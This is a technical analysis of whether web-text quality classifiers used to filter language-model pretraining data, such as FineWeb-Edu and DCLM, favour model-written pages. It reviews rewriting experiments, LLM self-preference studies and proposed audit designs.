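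A stricter filter therefore favours the rewritten pages more. This happens whenever two bell curves differ only in their mean, because the ratio between their upper tails grows as the cut-off rises. A developer who raises the cut-off to get cleaner data could end up with a larger share of model-written text.

The ratio of 1.7 is probably a little high, because the calculation assumes that every page's score rises by the same amount, and some pages score lower after rewriting. If a fifth of the originals that passed had failed once rewritten, the ratio would be about 1.5. It would fall to 1 only if about 70% of them had failed, which seems unlikely given that the average score rose after rewriting.

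### Is it Wikipedia's style or the model's?

Qwen changed two things at once. It put each page into an encyclopedic style, and it replaced a person's wording with a language model's. The rise in the score is the sum of both effects:

style effect = human rewrite − original

author effect = model rewrite − human rewrite

measured rise = style effect + author effect

The experiment had no human rewrites, so it measures only the sum of the style effect and the author effect, which is 0.30. If style accounts for all of it, a person who writes like an encyclopedia gets the same advantage as Qwen, and a chatbot's breezy marketing post gets none. If the author effect is large, model-written text has an advantage in any style.

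Rewriting also tidied the pages, removing the "lol" and smiley from the haiku post and adding headings to the examples. It changed the content slightly too. Qwen added a sentence at the end of the binary code exercise recommending it to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and treat their numbers as approximate.

A 2023 study of automated essay grading had found a similar result. Transformer models that learned to grade only from human essays scored GPT-written essays 10 to 15% higher than human-written ones. The GPT essays may have been better, so the higher scores don't prove a bias. But they do show that training on human examples does not by itself make a scorer mark down machine-written text.

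A much larger set of rewriting experiments at Hugging Face gives some evidence on other styles. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used small language models to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and other formats. Hugging Face's online companion to the paper gives the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifier scores before and after rewriting.

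Scores from the DCLM classifier rose in nearly every experiment, regardless of the format or the model that did the rewriting, while scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier fell in most of them. Hugging Face attributes the fall to the new formats, since the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives lower scores to tables, FAQs and mathematical notation.

FineWeb-Edu scored Qwen's encyclopedia articles above the originals but most of the Hugging Face rewrites below their source pages, so it doesn't give higher scores to everything a model writes. The drop for the rewrites is partly due to how the source pages were chosen. Most of the experiments started from pages with a FineWeb-Edu score of 4 or 5, which had much more room to fall than to rise. Pages picked for a very high score also tend to score lower after almost any change.

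This explanation doesn't work for DCLM, whose scores rose consistently across formats and generators. That suggests its classifier gives higher scores to model-written text in general, perhaps because it was trained on synthetic instructions. But these experiments had no human rewrites either, and most of the source pages had already passed a strict educational filter, so the results can't be used to calculate a pass-rate ratio for DCLM on an ordinary crawl.

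### Do higher scores pick out better training text?

A filter that lets in more model-written pages might still work as intended if the pages it lets in are useful. Testing this requires training models on the rewritten text, which was the main purpose of the Hugging Face experiments.

Niklaus and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each. In the standard setup, half of the tokens came from original pages with a FineWeb-Edu score of 4 or 5, and half came from pages in the same pool that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, had rewritten. They averaged each trained model's results over 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning, common sense, mathematics and tables.

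| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM pages, no rewriting | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites | 13.72 |
| Condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts | 13.11 |
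| Summaries | 13.01 |
| High-scoring FineWeb-Edu pages, no rewriting | 11.82 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |

Small gaps in this table mean little. When Niklaus and colleagues repeated some training runs with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of between 0.16 and 0.49 points. The difference between FAQs and tutorials could easily be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the 3.5-point difference between maths problems and unrewritten pages.

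The formats that worked best include the ones that the FineWeb-Edu classifier tends to score low. Wikipedia-style paraphrases, which resemble the text that raised scores in the Qwen experiment, were only average. Textbook-style passages performed worst, although the FineWeb-Edu grading scale gives its fourth point to pages that resemble a textbook chapter.

To test the relationship more formally, Hugging Face ranked its 90 experiments, leaving out seven with faulty scores, by classifier score and by average benchmark result. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

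| Classifier score | Correlation with the trained model's average |
|---|---|
| Increase in DCLM score through rewriting | 0.61 |
| DCLM score of the rewritten text | 0.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu score of the source pages | 0.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu score of the rewritten text | −0.08 |

The DCLM score is a moderate guide to which synthetic text is useful. Its correlation of 0.61 means it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the rankings (0.61² ≈ 0.37). The FineWeb-Edu score of the rewritten text is no guide. Its correlation is −0.08, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way for 83 experiments, so a strong positive relationship is very unlikely. The true margin is somewhat wider because many experiments shared the same source pages and prompts.

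The Hugging Face correlations compare whole datasets, each made with one prompt and one generator, so they can't show whether filtering within a dataset helps. A score that can't rank tables against tutorials might still separate a good tutorial from a garbled one. Developers do rely on the score to filter within synthetic datasets. The training recipe in *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, applies the FineWeb-Edu classifier to synthetic textbooks as well as to web pages. In the first training stage, it requires a score above 2.0 for the textbooks and above 2.75 for the web pages.

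Rewriting can make a page more useful for training even when it adds no information. The tea review's new score is therefore not necessarily a mistake, even though the rewrite contains nothing that the original lacked. Niklaus and colleagues made FAQs from pages that had scored only 0 or 1 and mixed them with high-scoring original pages. The resulting model averaged 14.39, almost the same as the 14.45 for FAQs made from pages that had scored 4 or 5. The source mattered more for tutorials, with averages of 12.99 for the low-scoring pages and 14.30 for the high-scoring ones.

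Some of the rise in a rewritten page's score may therefore reflect a real improvement in the page. Training a model on only the pages that crossed the cut-off in the Qwen experiment would show how much, but nobody has done this. The answer wouldn't affect the auditor's question, because even a useful rewritten page adds to the model-written share of the corpus.

The average also does not show that text with higher educational scores was worse training data for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Models trained on DCLM pages scored 9.25, and models trained on FineWeb pages with educational scores of 0 or 1 scored 8.95. Models trained on high-scoring FineWeb-Edu pages scored 7.51, and those trained on such pages rewritten as tables, with no original text mixed in, scored 6.05.

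### Variety is invisible to the score

A classifier that scores one page at a time can't measure how much the pages resemble each other. Niklaus and colleagues compared 10,000 maths problems from each of six small generators. Qwen 3 followed the instructions almost perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs started with the same ten characters, and it used only 40 different openings. SmolLM2, Hugging Face's own model, used 1,897 different openings, but only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3, and 23% of its outputs contained no digits.

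Models trained on SmolLM2's output still did better. Niklaus and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than consistency, and called Qwen 3's uniformity "template collapse".

The other generators fit this explanation less well. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings, nearly as many as SmolLM2, while Falcon 3 had only 476. Yet in an average of the 12 benchmark results that the paper gives for each generator over four formats, Falcon 3 comes second with 15.0, behind SmolLM2 with 16.0, and Gemma 3 comes second to last with 14.1, ahead of Qwen 3 with 13.9. Variety may still be part of the reason, since openings are a crude measure of it and these counts are for maths problems only. In any case, an auditor should check a sample of passing pages for repeated openings and structures.

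### A test that separates author from style

None of these experiments includes a human rewrite. A fuller test would start from pages known to be human-written and produce several versions of each.

| Version | Written by | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | A person | Baseline |
| Wikipedia-style rewrite | A person | Measures the style effect |
| Wikipedia-style rewrite | Several models | Measures the author effect, against the human rewrite |
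| Light polish in the original style | Several models | Represents edited pages |
| New page from the title alone | Several models | Represents ordinary chatbot articles |
| Wikipedia-style rewrite with wrong names and dates | Several models | Tests whether errors lower the score |

Researchers who build test sets for detectors have already solved some of the practical problems. *Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* (2024) used human texts from 2016 or earlier and had models complete, polish, expand, summarise and rewrite them. Its English and Chinese sources included news articles and academic papers, which are much cleaner than crawled web pages. Random pages from an old crawl are better for testing a quality filter, after the usual text extraction and basic filtering rules.

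Formatting can also affect the scores. *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human and AI texts in English and Russian, removed Markdown (the plain-text symbols that chatbots use for headings and bold type) and phrases such as "As a language model". An audit can test the effect of formatting by scoring the texts with and without it. If the advantage disappears without the formatting, the classifier was responding to the layout. Real websites turn much of this Markdown into ordinary headings before a crawler sees it, so the most realistic test puts every text into the same web template and extracts it again.

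All versions of a page should have about the same length, because length affects the two classifiers in different ways. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu can take in at most 512 tokens, so the opening of a long page can matter far more than the rest. DCLM's score depends on an average over all words and word pairs, which varies more for short texts. If the words were independent, halving the length would increase this random variation by about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41). The greater variation pushes more short pages past a strict cut-off, even if the average score is unchanged.

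The generators should include both current and older models, because a crawl contains the output of both. Results for each generator should also be reported separately, because an average ratio of 1.5 could mean that three models all have a ratio of 1.5, or that one has a ratio of 3 and the other two have 0.75.

Human rewrites are the most expensive part, and getting 10,000 of them is unrealistic, but a few hundred are enough to compare average scores. If the change in score varies between pages with a standard deviation of 1, then 200 human rewrites measure the average change to within about 0.14 points. That would be enough to tell whether people's Wikipedia-style versions gain 0.3 points, like Qwen's, or nothing. The auditor should run the finished rewrites through a good detector, in case the writers used a chatbot.

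The main result to report is the pass-rate ratio at the cut-off that the developer really uses. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 original pages pass and 1,200 of their model-written versions do, with 600 pages passing in both versions. The ratio is 1.5. Because the texts are matched, its uncertainty depends on the pages where only one version passes, here 200 originals and 600 model versions:

standard error of ln(r) = √((200 + 600) / (800 × 1,200)) ≈ 0.029

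This gives a 95% interval of about 1.42 to 1.59. With two unrelated samples of the same size, the interval would be about 1.38 to 1.63.

If 25% of the corpus is model-written before filtering, a ratio of 1.5 would raise that share to 33%, and a ratio of 0.5 would lower it to 14%.

A rise to 33% isn't necessarily harmful. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share of the training text from 10% to 90%, the average benchmark score rose from 15.1 to about 16.8 at 60%, then stayed level. But they used text that SmolLM2 had written specifically for training, and the text people publish with chatbots may be much less useful.

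### Matched pairs can't replace a sample of the crawl

The ratio from a matched test measures how the classifier treats the same content in different words. The model-written share after filtering also depends on what people use models to write about, so filtering can raise that share even when the matched test favors human-written text, or lower it when the test favors model-written text.

Imagine that the web has only educational and commercial pages, and that the filter keeps 14% of the human-written educational pages and 2% of the commercial ones. In both groups it keeps model-written pages at 1.7 times the human rate, so 23.8% and 3.4%. If human pages are split evenly between the groups, 8% of them pass. If 90% of model-written pages are commercial, only 5.4% of them pass:

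0.1 × 23.8% + 0.9 × 3.4% ≈ 5.4%

The overall ratio is then 0.68, even though the filter favours model-written text in both groups. Filtering would reduce the model-written share from 25% to about 18%. This drop comes from removing adverts, so it isn't evidence that the classifier recognises machine prose. The protection would disappear if people published more chatbot-written lessons and explanations.

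Measuring the model-written share of a crawl before and after the quality filter would give the overall ratio directly, but no such measurement seems to have been published for FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. Using real web data, Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the pages from a crawler trap, but those pages were random nonsense, unlike most model-written text.

The calculation itself is easy. Dividing the model-written share by the human share gives the odds that a page is model-written, and the filter multiplies these odds by r. Therefore

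r = odds after filtering / odds before filtering

If a detector flags 25% of pages as model-written before filtering and 33.3% after, the odds go from 1/3 to 1/2 and r is 1.5. With 10,000 pages in each sample, sampling error puts r between about 1.4 and 1.6. The auditor also has to correct for detector errors separately in each sample, because the filter changes the mix of pages.

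## Trace where the classifier's idea of quality came from

A pass-rate ratio above 1 shows that a filter favours model-written text, but not why. One possible reason is that language models helped define the filter's standard of quality. Some classifiers learned from model-written text, and others from grades that a model gave to web pages.

### What each classifier learned from

About half of DCLM's 200,000 positive examples come from a language model. Li and colleagues took 100,000 of them from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly GPT-4-generated instructions and answers. The rest come from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example pairs a question with its top-scoring answer, from a thread with at least three comments. Nearly all the positives therefore respond to a question or request, while the negatives are random web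 pages.

To choose these positives, Li and colleagues trained one classifier on each of four sets of examples, kept the tenth of pages that each classifier scored highest, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on those pages. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25. OpenWebText2 is a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to.

| Positive examples | Main average | MMLU |
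|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

With the same training settings but no classifier, the main average was 38.3. Selecting pages that resembled the three conventional sets was apparently worse than using no classifier.

The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4's text caused the gain, because it includes no classifier trained on OpenHermes alone or ELI5 alone. The human answers might have worked just as well by themselves.

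Mixing in human answers also dilutes GPT-4's influence less than one might expect. Suppose GPT-4 uses a phrase 20 times as often as ordinary web pages do, and ELI5 answers use it as often as web pages do. In an even mix of the two, the phrase is (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 times as common in the positives as in the negatives. A simple word-counting classifier weights each phrase by the natural logarithm of that ratio, here 2.4. If GPT-4 had written all the positives, the weight would be 3.0. DCLM's classifier learns its weights differently, but rewarding the phrase would also help it tell positives from negatives.

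The classifier in *GneissWeb*, IBM's filtered version of FineWeb, relies far more on model-written examples. The open model Mixtral 8x7B wrote 190,000 of its 200,000 positive examples, which include textbooks, blog posts and stories. The other 10,000 are web pages that the larger Mixtral 8x22B graded at least 4 out of 5, and the 200,000 negative examples are web pages it graded 2 or lower. Someone building a detector for Mixtral's writing would assemble a very similar training set, but IBM uses the classifier to keep the pages that such a detector would flag.

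IBM's full recipe combines this classifier with DCLM's and several other tests, but it still keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, which limits the effect. If two-thirds of human-written pages pass, model-written pages can't pass at more than 1.5 times that rate, because at that point all of them pass. With a filter that keeps a tenth of human-written pages, the ratio could in theory reach 10.

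*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier whose positive examples include OpenHermes, ELI5, textbook-style text generated by language models, real educational materials and highly graded web pages. The MiniCPM Team then trained each new version on pages that the previous version had sorted. If an early version overrates chatbot-like pages, some of them become positive examples for the next version, so the preference could grow. SynRank, a method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, deliberately uses synthetic data as positive examples.

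FineWeb-Edu's classifier instead learned from grades that Llama 3 70B gave to web pages. Hugging Face also tried two Mixtral models and a jury that combined their grades with Llama 3's, but found Llama 3 alone the most reliable. It wrote the grading instructions around school-level knowledge so that Llama 3 would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. The classifier's idea of quality therefore comes partly from those instructions and partly from Llama 3, which had itself learned from data that Meta selected with the help of Llama 2.

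*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used Mixtral 8x22B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B to grade the same 460,000 pages that Llama had graded for FineWeb-Edu. It fitted a small classifier to each set of grades and added DCLM's classifier as a third. Each classifier sorts the crawl into 20 groups of equal size, numbered 0 to 19, and each page keeps the highest of its three group numbers.

A page can therefore reach the top group on one classifier's score alone. If the three classifiers always agreed, 5% of pages would be in that group, and if their scores were unrelated, 14.3% would be (1 − 0.95³). The group holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers often disagree, although longer pages could explain part of that. If one classifier overrates chatbot prose, the other two can't lower the page's score.

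### Three possible reasons for a preference

A classifier could give model-written pages higher scores because they share the style of its positive examples. DCLM's classifier would then give higher scores to phrases and sentence patterns typical of GPT-4, and the effect should be strongest for text from GPT-4 and closely related models. A classifier trained on a model's grades could have a similar bias if the grading model gives higher grades to prose like its own.

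Topic and format could produce the same result even if a model's style didn't raise the score. People often ask chatbots for explanations, and both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu score explanations highly. If topic and format are the cause, a person's explanation of photosynthesis should score as well as a chatbot's.

The classifier might also favour predictable text. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their prose is usually easier for other language models to predict. If so, even text from models unrelated to the classifier's training data would have an advantage, which would grow if those models chose likely words more often.

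| Explanation | Text from an unrelated model | Human text on the same topic in the same format | After retraining on human-written positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared style | Smaller advantage | No advantage | Advantage disappears |
| Topic and format | Same advantage | Same advantage | Depends on the topics and formats of the new positives |
| Predictability | Advantage if equally predictable | Advantage only if equally predictable | Advantage may remain |

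DCLM's scores rose in nearly all of the rewriting experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, even though the rewrites came from small open models rather than GPT-4. This is evidence against the idea that the classifier favors only GPT-4's style. But chatbots from different companies share many habits, so the classifier may still favor a general chatbot style.

### Do language models favour their own writing?

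Nobody has tested these explanations directly on a pretraining filter. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a large language model judges text, as Llama did for FineWeb-Edu.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) tested three language models on news summaries for self-preference, in which a model rates its own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. Without special training, all three models could distinguish their own output from other text more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better or worse, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion.

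Later researchers questioned how much of this was bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises designs that draw the judges and the models they judge from the same pool. Each judge then has a different set of competitors, so the judges' results aren't comparable.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified a larger problem. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one simply because it can't solve the problem. To separate this from bias, they checked how readily the same model chose another model's wrong answer to the same problem.

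They reran four earlier sets of experiments, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that difficulty in judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. For the summaries Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed, with GPT-4 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. About half of the tests still showed a significant bias, which was often larger in bigger models. On MMLU questions, Qwen 2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points more than other models' wrong answers, though this result rests on only 50 questions.

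A judge's preference for its whole family of models matters more for a filter than its preference for its own text, because a crawl contains the output of many related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. The models that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb include a Llama model and Mistral's Mixtral, so family bias in the grades may be small.

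*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough design and did find a small family bias for Llama. The judges and writers came from the same four model families, but no judge saw text it had written itself. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The table shows the average support for each family's text, where 50% means a judge favoured it no more than its competitors.

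| Text from | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average advantage was 6.7 points. It did not shrink when the researchers controlled for text length and quality, or for human preferences on a subset of the texts. The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two texts swapped places. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels out a simple preference for whichever text comes first.

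Their results support predictability as part of the explanation for the same-family effect. A judge gave tokens a typical probability of about 50% in its own family's text and 25% in text from other families. When the researchers allowed for this difference, the effect fell by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability caused that part of it. General similarity in style, measured with embeddings, did not predict the judges' choices, but this measure can miss specific habits such as using lists or hedging.

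A preference can also pass from one model to another through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favoured "student" models trained on text from models related to the judge. The average bias score was 19.3% in one setting where the text came from a separate model that had inherited the judge's preferences. It was 8.9% when the text came from a model in the judge's own series, and 2.8% when it came from an older or newer series in the same family. If classifiers behave similarly, a preference specific to the GPT-4 answers in OpenHermes should be weak for text from OpenAI's 2026 models.

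Family bias can be tiny. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly texts showed 40 traits. Relative to GPT models, Gemini models scored 0.025 lower on average with the Claude judge than with the Gemini judge, and Claude models scored 0.016 higher. These ratings describe traits such as tone rather than quality, so they are weaker evidence about filters than Awuni's comparisons.

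Most of this work compares text from different models, but a filter also has to choose between model-written and human-written text. Laurito and colleagues tested that choice in a 2025 PNAS paper. They gave language models pairs of products, research papers or films, with one item described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the model-written description. Thirteen human research assistants showed a much weaker preference for model-written descriptions.

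Llama, which graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, could have had a similar bias, but it had little chance to favor its own writing directly because most of those pages came from before ChatGPT and people had written nearly all of them. A bias towards model-written text could reach the small classifier only if Llama gave higher grades to human pages that happened to resemble its own prose. The classifier could then learn what those pages had in common and score chatbot text higher for the same features. Much of a subtle preference could be lost in this process, because the grades are whole numbers and the embedding model stays fixed. The 6.7-point advantage therefore can't be used to estimate a filter's bias.

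### Search engines may be a closer comparison

FineWeb-Edu's classifier resembles a neural search engine more than it resembles a chatbot judge. Such a search engine converts queries and documents into embeddings and ranks the documents by how well their embeddings match the query's. The classifier uses an embedding model that the company Snowflake built for search.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite passages from search benchmarks while keeping their meaning. They put the original and rewritten passages in the same collection and ran the benchmark queries. Neural search models tended to rank the rewritten passages higher, an effect the researchers called source bias. Older methods that match keywords did not favour the rewritten passages.

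In *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Dai and other researchers traced the effect to predictability. They varied how predictable the rewritten passages were by changing the sampling temperature, and found that neural search models gave higher relevance scores to more predictable passages (those with lower perplexity). They argue that this happens because the search models start out as language models, and training them to match queries with documents doesn't fully separate a passage's relevance from its predictability.

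This only partly applies to FineWeb-Edu. A search engine compares a document with a query, while the classifier multiplies the document's embedding by fixed weights instead. If the embedding contains information about predictability, the classifier scores predictable pages higher only if Llama also tended to grade them higher. That seems plausible, because clear and orderly explanations are often predictable, but it is untested.

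DCLM's classifier is closer to the keyword methods because it only averages numbers for words and word pairs. It can reward common words and phrases that tend to occur in predictable text, but it can't calculate how predictable a passage is. Yet its scores rose more consistently than FineWeb-Edu's in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues. This suggests that the increase came from its positive examples, through either their chatbot style or their question-and-answer format.

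### The preference may be useful

Developers chose these positive examples because the resulting models did better, which is a good answer to the charge of bias. In DCLM, the set containing GPT-4's answers beat the next best by 3.5 points.

The MiniCPM Team tests candidate data before using it as positive examples for a classifier. It trains a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the candidate data. Only data that clearly improves the model becomes a source of positive examples. Each test takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the team's comparison, models trained on its filtered English data averaged 45.9, against 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for unfiltered FineWeb.

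Su and colleagues also checked their classifiers' scores against training results. They continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on pages from each of the 20 groups and used the average result on nine tasks to sort the groups into five quality levels. A group that the classifiers scored highly would have ended up in a lower level if the model trained on it did poorly on those tasks.

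These tests show that the classifiers find useful pages, but almost all of those pages were written by people. DCLM's pool, for example, ends in 2022. Li and colleagues found that human-written pages resembling GPT-4's answers and popular Reddit explanations make good training data. A newer page written by a chatbot may resemble them just as closely without being as useful. A person who clearly explains a software bug may have found the cause by experiment, while a chatbot may only be repeating what is already on the web.

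Part of the benefit could also come from the format of the benchmarks. OpenHermes consists of requests and answers, and many benchmarks consist of questions, so pages that resemble OpenHermes may give a model both knowledge and practice at answering questions. Li and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered with OpenHermes still benefited from later instruction tuning.

Su and colleagues describe their overall approach as a flywheel, in which better data produces better language models, which then write better synthetic data and judge quality better. The same loop could reinforce a bias. If a model overrates a certain kind of prose, its successor trains on more of that prose and may rate it even higher. The MiniCPM Team warns that grading by language models can introduce systematic noise, which is one reason it tests its positives through training. But those tests measure benchmark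 results, so the corpus could narrow unnoticed if the scores kept rising.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The best way to find out whether a filter favours text from the model that graded its training pages is to pair each of several grading models with each of several models that write text. Much of the material already exists. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that Su and colleagues fitted share the same 460,000 training pages and the same kinds of embedding model and regression. They differ mainly in whether Llama, Mixtral or Nemotron gave the grades.

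To test for a same-family advantage, researchers would need to have these three models rewrite the same human-written pages in the same format, then score every version with every classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored rewritten pages with all three classifiers, but their results can't show such an advantage because Qwen wrote all the rewrites and had given none of the grades.

Suppose the experiment produced the following average increases in score after rewriting. The numbers are invented.

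| Classifier trained on grades from | Llama's text | Mixtral's text | Nemotron's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Nemotron | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

These figures include a same-family bonus of exactly 0.10. They also rest on the assumptions that every classifier scores Llama's text 0.10 higher than the other models' text, and that the classifier trained on Llama's grades scores every text 0.10 lower than the other classifiers do.

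Reading across the top row makes the bonus for Llama look like 0.20, because that difference also includes the higher scores that Llama's text gets everywhere. Awuni and colleagues found that the same mistake, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's text was better.

They solved the problem by comparing different judges' support for the same text. That works for them because each judge has the same total amount of support to distribute. Classifiers have no such constraint, and reading down the first column of the imaginary table gives a bonus of zero. The correct value is the average of the three matching cells minus the average of the other six:

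0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10

Each classifier and each writer has equal weight in both averages, so general generosity and general text quality cancel out.

A bonus of 0.10 would have a modest effect on the corpus, raising the pass rate from 8.7% to about 10.4% under the bell curve fitted earlier to FineWeb-Edu's scores. Most of the increases in the imaginary table are unrelated to family, and explaining them requires other comparisons.

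For classifiers like DCLM's, the experiment should vary the positive examples instead of the grades. ELI5 provides human answers to many thousands of questions. Several language models could answer the same questions at about the same length, and researchers could train one classifier on each model's answers and another on the human answers, using the same negative examples for all of them. Training fastText classifiers takes little compute, so most of the compute would go to generating the answers. Each classifier could then score new text from every model, along with human text on the same topics and in the same formats.

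If only the classifiers trained on model-written answers favour model-written text, shared style is the likely reason, and developers could remove the preference by training on human-written positive examples instead. If the classifier trained on human answers favours model-written text just as much, something else must be the cause. Comparing the model-written text with human text on the same topics and in the same format would show whether topic and format explain the difference.

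To test whether predictability raises a text's score, the experiment should sample each model at several temperatures and measure the perplexity of the texts with a language model from outside the experiment. If scores rise as perplexity falls while the content stays the same, replacing the positive examples probably won't remove the classifier's preference. Developers would then have to correct the scores for predictability, which could also lower the scores of clear, conventional human prose.

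## Check what else the filter removes

A quality filter also changes which human writing reaches the corpus. Even a filter that rejects every bad page may accept some kinds of good pages far more often than others, which makes the corpus less varied.

### How good pages can make a narrow corpus

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the crawl, s(x) its quality score and τ the cut-off. After filtering, the probability becomes

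p_kept(x) = p(x) / Z if s(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the share of all pages that pass. Adding this up over every page in a genre gives

genre's share after filtering = share before × (genre's pass rate / Z)

A genre that passes at twice the average rate therefore doubles its share.

Suppose a crawl has three genres, and 30% of the pages in each are good. The filter keeps only good pages, but it scores explanations highest.

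| Genre | Share of crawl | Pages that are good | Pages kept | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 20% | 30% | 30% | 63.8% |
| News | 30% | 30% | 8% | 25.5% |
| Personal writing | 50% | 30% | 2% | 10.6% |

The filter keeps 9.4% of the crawl, none of it by mistake. But it discards more than two thirds of the good pages and cuts personal writing from half of the text to about a tenth.

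A filter can remove useful text before benchmark scores fall. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tracked how much of a filtered crawl resembled books as the filter became stricter. The book-like text started to disappear before the trained models got worse at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel. Text resembling medical abstracts also declined slightly before results fell on a test of medical questions.

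### Why a filter rejects part of its own reference set

Developers often describe a quality classifier as a way to find web pages that resemble a trusted reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages gives a page the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

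where p_ref and p_web are the page's probabilities in the reference set and on the web. The score depends on the ratio of the two, so a page scores highest if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web.

Suppose news makes up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. News would score 0.67 and physics problems 0.91. A strict filter would keep the physics problems and drop the news, even though the reference set contains ten times as much news.

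*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained the same way as DCLM's. On real text, it gave many well-formed texts, particularly ones resembling news articles, a 0% probability of being high quality, and gave some meaningless strings of symbols 100%.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the effect of this by ranking pages from RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset, with each of several reference sets. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller fractions of the pages, taken from the top of each ranking. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its loss on the reference set used for its ranking.

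Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although it dipped at the strictest settings when the reference set was mathematical text. The loss on the reference set usually fell and then rose. With two of the sets, OpenOrca (instructions with answers from GPT models) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The loss fell steadily only when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself.

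To find out why, they sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by its own classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, the models got better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. In effect, the filter discarded the part of the reference set that looked most like ordinary web text.

Filtering can improve benchmark results because the discarded text may be the least useful for the benchmark. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved on ARC-Easy after fine-tuning on the top tenth of KnowledgePile, but not after fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set.

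Another experiment tested whether a developer with unlimited reference text should train on it directly. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web dataset, which gave them a new reference set large enough for training. They then trained a second classifier on this set and used it to select the top 1% of pages. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set itself.

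These gains don't necessarily mean that the classifier measures quality. If training worked perfectly, a model would learn to predict a certain kind of text best by training on that kind. In practice, noisy text is hard to learn from, so a model trained on clean text may predict noisy text better than a model trained on noisy text. Nait Saada and colleagues propose using this effect to test whether one dataset is really cleaner than another.

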